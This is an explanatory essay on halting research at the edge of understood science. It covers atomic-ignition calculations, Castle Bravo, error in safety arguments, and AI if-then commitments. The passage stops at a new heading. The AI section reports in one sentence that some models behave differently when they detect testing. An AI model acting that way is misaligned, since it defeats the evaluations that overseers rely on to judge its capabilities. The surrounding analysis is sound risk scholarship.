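# Halting research at the limits of understood physics and biology: the precedents and what they show for advanced AI

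## What does it mean to halt or bound research whose dangers are not understood?

A halt is a deliberate stop to a line of work. Researchers can call one or a government can impose it, and it may last a few months or be permanent. Some of the hardest arguments about halts arose when scientists could not fully describe what an experiment might do. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project asked in 1942 whether the bomb might set the atmosphere alight. In 1974 molecular biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which they make by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. Later disputes have been about particle colliders, gene editing that children would inherit, and gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter. The newest disputes are about mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from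 mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses) and advanced artificial intelligence.

The people involved all faced much the same choice about whether to continue. The next experiment might be harmless or disastrous, and researchers could learn part of the answer only by going on. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how to regulate a dangerous technology, distinguishes learning by developing the technology further, which is risky because the step can't be reversed, from learning by waiting, which delays benefits people want now. Restraint today therefore preserves the option to stop later if bad news arrives in the meantime.

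That option has value only if people use the wait to run relevant tests or calculations, and if they can still stop the research when the results arrive. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is young, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily.

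### Two kinds of ignorance

Sometimes people know the mechanism of harm but lack good numbers for it. A driver coming to a bend on a wet road knows how a car skids, but not how much grip the tyres have today. More measurement would help, and so would slowing down.

At other times nobody has thought of the mechanism. For decades manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and spray cans because these gases were inert and, by the usual tests, less hazardous than the substances they replaced. Scientists did not propose a way for CFCs to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere until 1974. *Twelve late lessons*, a European Environment Agency review of such cases, says that before then people had not appreciated even the possibility of an ozone hole. A risk assessment from 1950 could have been right about every hazard it listed and still have missed ozone depletion.

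The agency draws slightly finer distinctions between risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities; uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for the probabilities; and ignorance, where some of the outcomes are unknown. The wet road falls somewhere between risk and uncertainty, and CFCs before 1974 are a case of ignorance. The agency also separates ignorance across a whole society from ignorance among decision-makers when someone elsewhere already has the answer. Better communication can remedy the second kind, which is one practical reason to show a worrying experiment to outsiders before running it.

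People can rank experiments by how bad a surprise would be, even when they don't understand the mechanism that would cause it. Chemists knew early on that CFCs were artificial, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere. From those facts alone, they could have worked out that any harm would take many years to go away. By the same reasoning, a mistake about an organism that reproduces would be worse than a mistake about a chemical that breaks down in a day. The weakness of ranking experiments this way is that it must also flag many novel, persistent things that would never have hurt anyone.

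A lack of evidence of harm is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for it. British officials identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986, and their early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. The government kept citing a lack of evidence while nobody was looking for any. According to the European Environment Agency, research to check the belief began only in 1989, and eventually showed that cows did pass the disease to their calves.

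### Five responses

Faced with either kind of ignorance, researchers and governments have done one of five things, or some blend of them.

Researchers can run an experiment as planned if a calculation shows that the feared event is impossible or improbable enough to ignore. This approach suits a known mechanism with uncertain numbers. It doesn't protect against a mechanism that nobody included in the calculation, and even for a known mechanism, the result is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when the calculated chance of disaster is very small, the chance of a hidden flaw in the argument may be far larger.

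Researchers can proceed with a safety margin by keeping their work a set distance from the point where they think danger begins. Structural engineers do this when they make a beam several times stronger than its expected load requires. The encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* notes that many such measures protect against unknown sources of failure as well as calculated ones. The extra strength can help a beam carry an unforeseen load, but it will not help if the ground gives way. Setting a margin also requires a measurable quantity that rises as the danger comes closer.

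Researchers can proceed behind containment, using physical barriers or deliberately weakened organisms to keep an experiment's products from spreading. This lets them work without knowing what the products would do in the outside world. They do need to know how the products could get there, but that is usually an easier question. Because barriers fail, designers use several, and each has to be good enough to work when the ones before it have failed. The essay *Safe Design* illustrates this with the Titanic, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats.

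Margins and barriers are standard engineering tools. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the literature and sorts them into four families: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. A margin is a safety reserve. Containment draws on the other families. For example, a bacterium bred to die outside the laboratory is inherently safe design, and a rule about who may enter the room is a procedural safeguard. Engineers who use these tools have normally accepted that somebody will build the thing, but the two remaining responses do not assume this.

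Researchers can pause work until they meet an exit condition, which is whatever they must know or do before the work may resume. A moratorium is a declared pause of this kind on a named class of work. The exit condition is the most important part, because without one nobody can tell whether the pause has achieved its purpose.

They can also renounce the work, with no plan to return to it. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued for this in a 2000 essay about future technologies and called it relinquishment. Renunciation makes most sense when the first success would itself be the disaster, because precautions taken afterwards could not help. It also means giving up every benefit the work might have brought, including knowledge that might have shown the fear to be groundless.

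Almost every real case combines more than one kind of response. The biologists of 1974 paused their research and then resumed it under containment, and the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition looked for a safety margin in their calculation. The table gives the main response in each case.

| Year | Work | Feared harm | Response | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–46 | First atomic bombs | Ignition of the atmosphere | Calculation, with a margin | Manhattan Project leaders |
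| From 1945 | Handling of fissile material | Accidental chain reaction | Margin | Los Alamos, later regulators |
| 1974–76 | Recombinant DNA | New pathogens or cancer-causing bacteria | Pause, then containment | Biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health |
| 1999–2000 | Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider | A form of matter that converts the Earth | Calculation | Brookhaven National Laboratory |
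| 2008 | Large Hadron Collider | A black hole that consumes the Earth | Calculation | CERN |
| 2012–13 | Bird flu adapted to mammals | Pandemic | Pause | Influenza researchers |
| 2014–17 | Gain-of-function research | Pandemic | Pause in federal funding | US government |
| From 2015 | Heritable human gene editing | Harm to children and their descendants | Pause, with legal bans in many countries | Scientific summits, legislatures |
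| 2023–26 | Frontier AI models | Help with weapons, loss of human control | Work continued, with conditional promises | AI developers |
| 2024 | Mirror life | Infections that immune systems miss | Renunciation unless shown to be safe | Scientists, by public appeal |
| 2025 | Gain-of-function research | Pandemic | Pause in federal funding | US president |

In many of these rows the people who took the decision also wanted the results.

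### What is different about an AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a very large network of simple processing units, with billions or trillions of connection strengths, called weights. Its abilities come from training rather than from rules written by programmers. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over weeks or months so that the network gets better at a simple task, such as predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Performance on the training task does not directly show whether the model can, for example, break into a computer or advise on growing a pathogen. Researchers cannot yet determine this from the weights, so they rely largely on testing the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report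 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Testers look for the abilities they have thought of, and some models now behave differently when they can tell a test from real use. Developers can therefore name several dangers in advance but cannot list everything the next model will be able to do.

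Many developers have answered with if-then commitments, which are promises to take a set action if a model reaches a set capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a malicious novice to a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, its developer may offer the model only in settings where determined users fail to extract that help, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it, and would probably have to pause development once warning signs appeared. Much of the appeal of such a promise is that people can agree on it whether they think the danger is close or will never come. In the terms used above, it is a pause with one condition for starting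 and another for ending, plus a margin if the trigger is set below the dangerous capability. Because the promise has to name that capability, it works best against dangers somebody has already imagined. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary. In the versions current in December 2025, OpenAI and Meta committed to stopping development at the highest level of danger, while Amazon committed only to withholding public release until it had safeguards in place.

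### Which cases survive to serve as precedents

The table includes cases in which people weighed a danger they could not fully describe while they could still stop, and recorded enough of their reasoning for others to follow it. Nuclear criticality fits these criteria less well because its accidents have killed people, but it shows in detail how engineers keep a safety margin. The table is not a random sample, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often halts succeed.

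Other collections show how much the choice of cases affects the conclusion. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reviews 34 case studies from the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* and finds precautionary action in five. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, looks for cases of restraint and finds many. For instance, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Both findings can be true because the first collection started from slow responses and the second from abandoned technologies.

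Maas thinks even that list is probably too short. People remember weapons that were built better than those that were only planned. When a government gives something up because of its risks, later readers tend to assume that it would never have worked. The same must be true of laboratory research. A scientist who quietly decides against an experiment writes no paper about it, so the record over-represents halts that were public and contested, which may well have been the difficult ones. But caution may also be rarer than the record suggests, because many of the abandoned projects in the essay were dropped because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and a laboratory that secretly breaks a moratorium leaves no record either.

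A stranger gap concerns disasters that would have left nobody to report them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates it with a toy model. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some stretch of the past, and Q the probability that humans come through it. If people are sure to be around when no catastrophe happens, Bayes' rule gives the probability that survivors will find one in their history:

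P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

Suppose a catastrophe was as likely as not, and humans had a one in ten chance, Q, of surviving it. Only one in eleven of the histories with survivors would include the catastrophe, so survivors who judged the danger from their past would underestimate it more than fivefold. As Q falls towards zero, a past without catastrophes stops providing any information about how likely they were.

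This problem affects some rows of the table more than others. Doctors would have recorded an epidemic caused by recombinant bacteria, so the decades without one are real evidence of safety, but nobody would have survived to record the ignition of the atmosphere. Some of the harms people fear from AI would leave witnesses, and the worst would not. *Technology Speed Limits* judges the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on "giant AI experiments" to have been premature, on the grounds that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught a great deal. That is a fair use of the record for harms that leave witnesses, but not for extinction, because nobody would have been alive to reach a different verdict.

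Even a complete record would have limits. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and repeats their cautions that each episode happened once and that nobody can rerun it with a different decision. Hatz still defends the comparisons, partly because they can be useful where they fail. If a measure worked for uranium because inspectors could find and weigh the material, a regulator who knows this can also see what software lacks.

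## How did physicists conclude that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere?

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse into heavier ones. Nuclei repel each other because they are all positively charged, so fusion needs enough heat to make them collide at very high speed, as they do in the core of the Sun. The inside of an exploding atomic bomb is briefly hotter than the Sun's core. Air is about four-fifths nitrogen, a fairly light element, so in 1942 the physicists planning the American bomb had to consider whether the explosion might make some of the nitrogen around it fuse. If that released enough heat to make the next layer fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

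### From Berkeley to Trinity

In 1942, a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley, California, was discussing a second kind of bomb, in which a fission explosion would ignite a vessel of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller, a member of the group, asked why the same thing should not happen in air. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, called it a terrible possibility and took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, which fits the Berkeley meeting better than the July 1943 date in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023). Compton was a good person to ask because he had won a Nobel Prize for studying how X-rays scatter off electrons, and the answer would depend on how fast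 very hot air loses energy as X-rays.

Hans Bethe, who had worked out the fusion reactions that power the Sun, was also at Berkeley and checked the idea himself. In a 1991 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled calculating whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and finding it "just incredibly unlikely". He said this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer too once he was back from Michigan. Teller later assigned the physicist Emil Konopinski to work on a fuller calculation at Los Alamos.

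Nearly all of this comes from memory. Bethe was speaking almost fifty years afterwards, and Compton first gave his account in a 1956 memoir. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but they never published it. The closest to a contemporary record is a passage in the official history of Los Alamos, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). David Hawkins wrote that part in 1946 and 1947. According to Hawkins, the physicists assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react in the most energetic way possible and as readily as theory allowed. Even with these assumptions, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. At 3 million electronvolts, or about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times the one they had calculated for burning deuterium,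 and even further above the temperature of a fission bomb.

Physicists had calculated a safety margin early in the project, though Hawkins gives the result without the working. There may also have been some measurements. According to Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, physicists at the University of Notre Dame ran secret wartime accelerator experiments that supported Compton's estimate of how fast a fireball would radiate its energy away. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, which was the other half of the problem.

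The first test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and released about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. Beforehand, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe took this for a joke to relieve the tension, and said his own worry was that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, a senior science administrator who was watching, saw the flash last so much longer than he expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

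Teller's view in October 1945 is harder to interpret. He wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". But he was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make Trinity sound riskier.

### Why burning air would go out

The fullest surviving calculation is the Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Konopinski, Teller and a colleague, Cloyd Marvin, finished it in August 1946, after the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. Its reasoning is probably close to what the laboratory used during the war, but its numbers may not be the ones people were relying on at Trinity.

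The method is a comparison of two rates. Hot air gains energy when its nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses energy when its electrons radiate. The three physicists called the ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

Physicists compared the rate at which heated air would lose energy with the rate at which nuclear reactions in it would produce energy. If the ratio of loss to production is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out, but if it is below 1, the reaction grows. Because the physicists did not know several of the quantities involved, they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure.

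Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The physicists assumed that every fusion would yield 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when the nuclei form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Chemically burning a molecule of fuel yields a few electronvolts. Another reaction between nitrogen nuclei would release more than 17.7 MeV, but it is rare, and much of its energy would leave as gamma rays, which would not help keep the air hot.

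They then needed the cross section, a measure of how likely two nuclei are to react when they meet. Nobody had measured it for two nitrogen nuclei, so they used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and assumed that every contact led to fusion, although real nuclei often bounce off each other. In a second version, they kept the 2 barns only for collisions energetic enough to overcome the electrical repulsion. For slower collisions, they counted only the small chance, allowed by quantum mechanics, that a nucleus would tunnel through the repulsion. The second version is more realistic at low temperatures, and the two agree at very high ones.

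The physicists made two further assumptions about where the energy goes. The first was that the new particles would deposit all their energy nearby, with none escaping to colder air. The second was that nuclei would share energy among themselves before passing any to the electrons, because particles of similar mass exchange energy quickly. The electrons would therefore stay much cooler than the nuclei and radiate less, so this assumption also favours ignition.

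With these choices anyone can work out the rate of gain for each nitrogen nucleus:

gain = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, σ is the cross section, and v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The formula includes a factor of one half because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Physicists often give very high temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, v is roughly a sixteenth of the speed of light, and the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

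Hot air would lose energy mainly through bremsstrahlung, the X-rays that electrons give off when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they escape and take their energy with them. Stars can burn steadily because they trap these X-rays. Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Sun's temperature falls so gradually from centre to surface that radiation takes a very long time to get out, whereas a bomb heats a small volume with cold surroundings. Even a fireball big enough to trap its own radiation would not keep burning, because the radiation filling it would absorb far more energy than nitrogen fusion could supply.

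Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. They called it "disquieting" that the safety factor, the ratio of loss to gain, drops quickly as the air gets hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. At that point each nucleus would lose about 2.1 MeV per microsecond and gain 1.3.

The safety factor of 1.6 is much smaller than the 60 in Hawkins's official history, but the two apply to different temperatures. Hawkins also doesn't say how the earlier calculation treated the electrons, so the drop need not mean that anyone had found a mistake. The 1.6 was calculated with every uncertain quantity adjusted to make ignition more likely, and at a temperature no bomb comes near. Bethe put the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, more than 100,000 times cooler. A bomb has to heat its own casing and machinery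 as well as its fuel, and this inert material lowers the temperature before the heat reaches the air. Even at 20 million degrees, he calculated, the reactions that matter most in stars would replace at most one part in 10²⁶ of the energy lost to radiation.

LA-602 adds another energy loss, from a form of Compton scattering. X-rays leave a small fireball without hitting anything, but in a large one they are likely to strike hot electrons on the way out. On average, each collision transfers energy from the electron to the X-ray, so a fireball in air would lose energy faster as it grew. The report estimated that this would quench the reaction within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

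### How much air would a bomb have to heat?

Energy losses exceeding gains would be enough to prevent ignition, but LA-602 also examines whether a bomb could create the dangerous conditions at all. Heating a small volume of air would not ignite the atmosphere, because the alpha particles from any fusion would escape into the cold air around it. They travel about 57 metres before they give up their energy, so the hot region would have to be a sphere of at least that radius.

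| Quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Volume of a sphere of 57 m radius | 780,000 cubic metres |
| Atomic nuclei in that much air | 4 × 10³¹ |
| Energy to heat it to 10 MeV | 7.5 × 10³² MeV |
| Energy from complete fission of 1 kg | 5 × 10²⁶ MeV |
| Fissile material needed, if all its energy heats the air | 1.5 million kg |
| Fissile material needed, if 1% of its energy does | 150 million kg |
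| Material that fissioned at Trinity | 1 kg |

The 1% row is more realistic, because a fission bomb puts most of its energy into radiation. On that basis, Trinity was about 150 million times too small to ignite the atmosphere.

The example is less comforting for hydrogen bombs. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller pointed out that burning deuterium radiates little, so more of its energy could go into heating the air. They also considered fusions that produce carbon and oxygen nuclei, which stop much sooner than alpha particles do, so a sphere of about 7 metres would be large enough. Its volume is some 540 times smaller, so the energy needed falls to around 50 megatons of TNT, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of that size in 1961. That bomb could not have delivered all its energy to such a small ball of air, and the carbon and oxygen reaction releases less energy than the one with magnesium,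 so the safety factor would be higher. Still, the argument that no bomb was big enough, which was excellent in 1945, had become weaker by 1961. The finding that hot air loses energy faster than it gains it does not depend on the size of the bomb.

The physicists also considered whether hydrogen might react with nitrogen, since an explosion at sea would throw up clouds of steam. They judged that this could not add much, because a hydrogen nucleus is a smaller target and the reactions release less energy. Particles from one fusion reaction might also hit other nitrogen nuclei and cause further reactions. But the measured cross sections, available at least for neutrons, peaked at about an eighth of a barn, far below the 2 barns the physicists had already allowed for.

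### Doubts and later checks

The abstract of LA-602 calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but the last page is more cautious. There the three physicists allowed that some less simple mode of burning might sustain itself, even though the one they had analysed could not. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but asked for more work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was poor.

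Wiescher and Langanke mention a reaction that LA-602 leaves out. Neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air by the 1960s. This reaction cannot spread by itself, so the omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition. Still, three specialists studying what a bomb would do to the nitrogen in the air left out an effect that turned out to be global.

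Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year, complained about this sort of gap in a letter to Bethe in March 1946. The US Navy planned to explode atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that summer, one of them under water. Bridgman wrote that he knew little nuclear physics but did not believe that even the best mind could imagine what might happen under conditions so far beyond past experience. He found the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". He also feared that the public might turn against science altogether if it learned that scientists had relied on a flimsy argument. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

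Bethe's *Bulletin* article appeared the same month and reads like an answer, perhaps unintentionally, to people such as Bridgman. In response to the charge that physicists were extrapolating too far, he said they were extrapolating to lower energies, where surprises are less likely. Nuclei in the air around a bomb move more slowly than those physicists routinely study in laboratories. The main danger at low energies was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. Even when he assumed the strongest possible resonance, the reaction fell short of what was needed to ignite the atmosphere by many powers of ten.

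Bethe had a second argument that did not depend on laboratory work. Stars contain all the common elements of air and water, at up to 20 million degrees, and if those elements reacted easily, the stars would have used them up or would shine far more brightly. Bethe admitted that astronomers' knowledge of temperatures inside stars was itself partly theoretical, so he treated this argument only as support. I think the two arguments together are still stronger than a more careful version of either one, because they have different weak points.

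Experiments on nitrogen came later. In 1952, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee began operating a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, that could fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen. Alexander Zucker, the young physicist in charge, later said that for security reasons nobody had told the team directly why the government wanted the data. The team published its first results in 1953, after the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test in November 1952. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than assumed in LA-602. Wiescher's own paper says that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate. The two accounts are compatible because that paper also describes the estimate as a crude upper limit, and the measured value was below it.

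Experience with deuterium, which fuses far more readily than nitrogen, provided another kind of evidence. Bethe recalled that in 1942 the Berkeley group thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily. Igniting it turned out to be very difficult, even for people trying hard.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist in Illinois, revived the question by warning in the *Bulletin* of an "ultimate catastrophe" in the air or the oceans. Bethe and others dismissed the article, but it seems to have prompted a new study by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, published in 1979. They considered both detonations in which the hot matter and its radiation reach similar temperatures and those in which the matter stays much hotter than the radiation. They proved that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans can sustain a spreading nuclear detonation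 under any circumstances.

Weaver and Wood also calculated that an ocean could burn if it held about twenty times as much deuterium as the real one and was ignited with 20 million megatons of energy, 400,000 times the energy of the Soviet bomb of 1961. Knowing these thresholds gives better assurance than a safety factor at one chosen temperature, because later designers can work out how far they are from the danger.

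### The "three in a million" figure

In a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton about the risk of vaporising the Earth. She wrote that he would not have gone ahead if calculation had put the chance above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Popular accounts often say that the Manhattan Project accepted a risk of three in a million, a number that comes from Buck's article.

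No known calculation produced such a probability. Hawkins and LA-602 both give ratios of energy loss to energy gain, such as 60 or 1.6. To get a probability from these, someone would have had to estimate how likely the true values were to be worse than the assumed ones by that factor. The figure also fell just under the limit, which seems a little too convenient. *Nautilus* notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the detailed calculations. The number has since changed in retelling, and a note to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million.

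Compton may still have had some limit in mind. He told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which suggests he thought some answers would have ruled out the bomb. Drawing on this story, some AI researchers call the chance of losing control of an advanced system the "Compton constant".

In his reply to Dudley, Bethe wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been more guarded in 1946, when he wrote that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins" but that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test. He also granted that some scientists might see a remote chance of an error in the theory. The two statements are consistent if "impossible" means that the known laws of physics forbid ignition. Physicists could still make mistakes in applying those laws, as weapons designers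 did in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force they had predicted.

Bethe was right about the physics, as later work confirmed. But that doesn't establish what a careful person should have believed in July 1945, before anyone had measured how nitrogen fuses.

### Who was told, and could the answer have stopped the bomb?

Physicists inside a secret project made the decision. Teller raised the danger, Bethe and Konopinski did the calculations, and Oppenheimer took the matter to Compton. In these accounts, no one puts the question to an elected official. The only national leader who appears in a conversation of this kind is Adolf Hitler. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted"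 at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Germany gave up on building a bomb for practical reasons, chiefly doubts that it could finish one in time.

The American public heard more about the danger of atmospheric ignition, and heard it sooner, than the usual story suggests. Bethe opened his 1946 article by noting how much people were already discussing the danger. Readers had his conclusions, but the fuller calculation was in LA-602, which stayed secret until the 1970s, so outsiders could not check it.

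It is harder to say whether a finding that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere would have stopped the project. The timing would have made stopping easier, since Teller raised the concern three years before the test, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed. Oppenheimer took him seriously enough to travel halfway across the country. Compton's remark about the Nazis also suggests that the project would have stopped, but he published it long after the war, when he had nothing to lose by saying it.

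However, work on the bomb continued while the physicists calculated, and no surviving wartime document sets a result at which they would have stopped. By Compton's account, he and Oppenheimer agreed in Michigan that they needed further experiments to be sure. The nitrogen fusion experiments had to wait for the Oak Ridge cyclotron, and nobody delayed Trinity for them. The physicists were working during a war, and for most of it they had a German bomb to fear. If their first result had been worrying, they would probably have replaced their most pessimistic assumptions with realistic ones. That would have been reasonable, since the assumptions were deliberately extreme, but it would have been hard to distinguish from looking for a justification to continue. They never faced that choice, because they had a favourable answer within weeks or months and every later check was also favourable.

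## How much can a safety calculation be trusted when the science may be wrong?

Los Alamos was right about the atmosphere, but less than eight years after LA-602 it badly underestimated the yield of one of its own bombs. On 1 March 1954, in a test named Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons). Accounts of the predicted yield vary. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6, and Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8. Even 8 megatons is only about half the actual yield.

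### The reaction nobody counted

The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was the lighter form, lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers relied on this reaction and treated lithium-7 as inert in their calculations. But a fast enough neutron also breaks up lithium-7, yielding helium, tritium and another neutron, so the lithium-7 acted as fuel too.

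Very little had been published about this. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that one of the first peer-reviewed papers on these reactions came out on the day of the test. That paper estimated a cross section of 50 millibarns for one way of making tritium from lithium-7. The modern figure is 302. By July, Los Alamos had arrived at 325, give or take 75, mostly from measurements that already existed. The laboratory could probably have reached a good estimate sooner if anyone there had thought it mattered.

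Fallout from the Castle Bravo test spread over 7,000 square miles. It irradiated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The Americans evacuated islanders and their own personnel, and the atoll of Rongelap became uninhabitable, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. The outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

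The people who made this mistake were the world's leading experts in the physics of hydrogen bombs, and they knew the stakes were high. The method of LA-602 might have prevented the mistake. LA-602 assumed the largest plausible cross section for nitrogen because no measurement was available. Doing the same for lithium-7 would have exposed the danger, but someone would first have had to recognize that lithium-7 called for a pessimistic assumption.

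### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as one of their examples. They start from the observation that a safety report which puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion is giving the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability has another part:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

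The upright bar means "given that". Suppose a reader thinks a very solid-looking argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand if it were. The second part of the formula, which covers a flawed argument, is then one in a million, and the report's one in a billion adds almost nothing to it. The reader should put the risk at about a thousand times the report's figure. A claim that disaster is impossible, such as Bethe's about the atmosphere, makes only the first part of the formula zero, so the risk from a flawed argument remains.

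Correcting for a possible hidden flaw in a safety calculation matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. If a report gives a 10% chance of disaster, the correction might raise it to 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. By one statistical estimate, it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. For arithmetic errors, they use the rate at which hospital staff get drug doses wrong, which is about 1–2% even though a life may depend on the dose. They think risk specialists are more careful,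 though not by many orders of magnitude, and estimate one error per thousand simple calculations.

They also divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The arithmetic can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The model can leave something out, as at Castle Bravo, where the physicists understood the general theory. Or the theory itself can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was warming it from within. A safety argument has to avoid all three failures, so its chance of being sound is the product of three probabilities.

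The formula follows from the rules of probability, but the numbers put into it are much less certain. Biomedical papers and drug charts are an odd guide to error rates in physics, and Ord and colleagues concede that errors may be less common in the hard sciences. Hundreds of hostile readers will also check a calculation about the end of the world, and few retracted papers faced that scrutiny. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is even less certain, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. Most mistakes in safety arguments are harmless, because a bad proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous.

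Some critics say that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, addresses a similar worry and says it has little bearing on AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own work. If a reader is 90% sure that their whole approach is mistaken, the remaining 10% is enough to raise the one-in-a-billion risk to about one in ten million.

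### What cosmic rays have already tested

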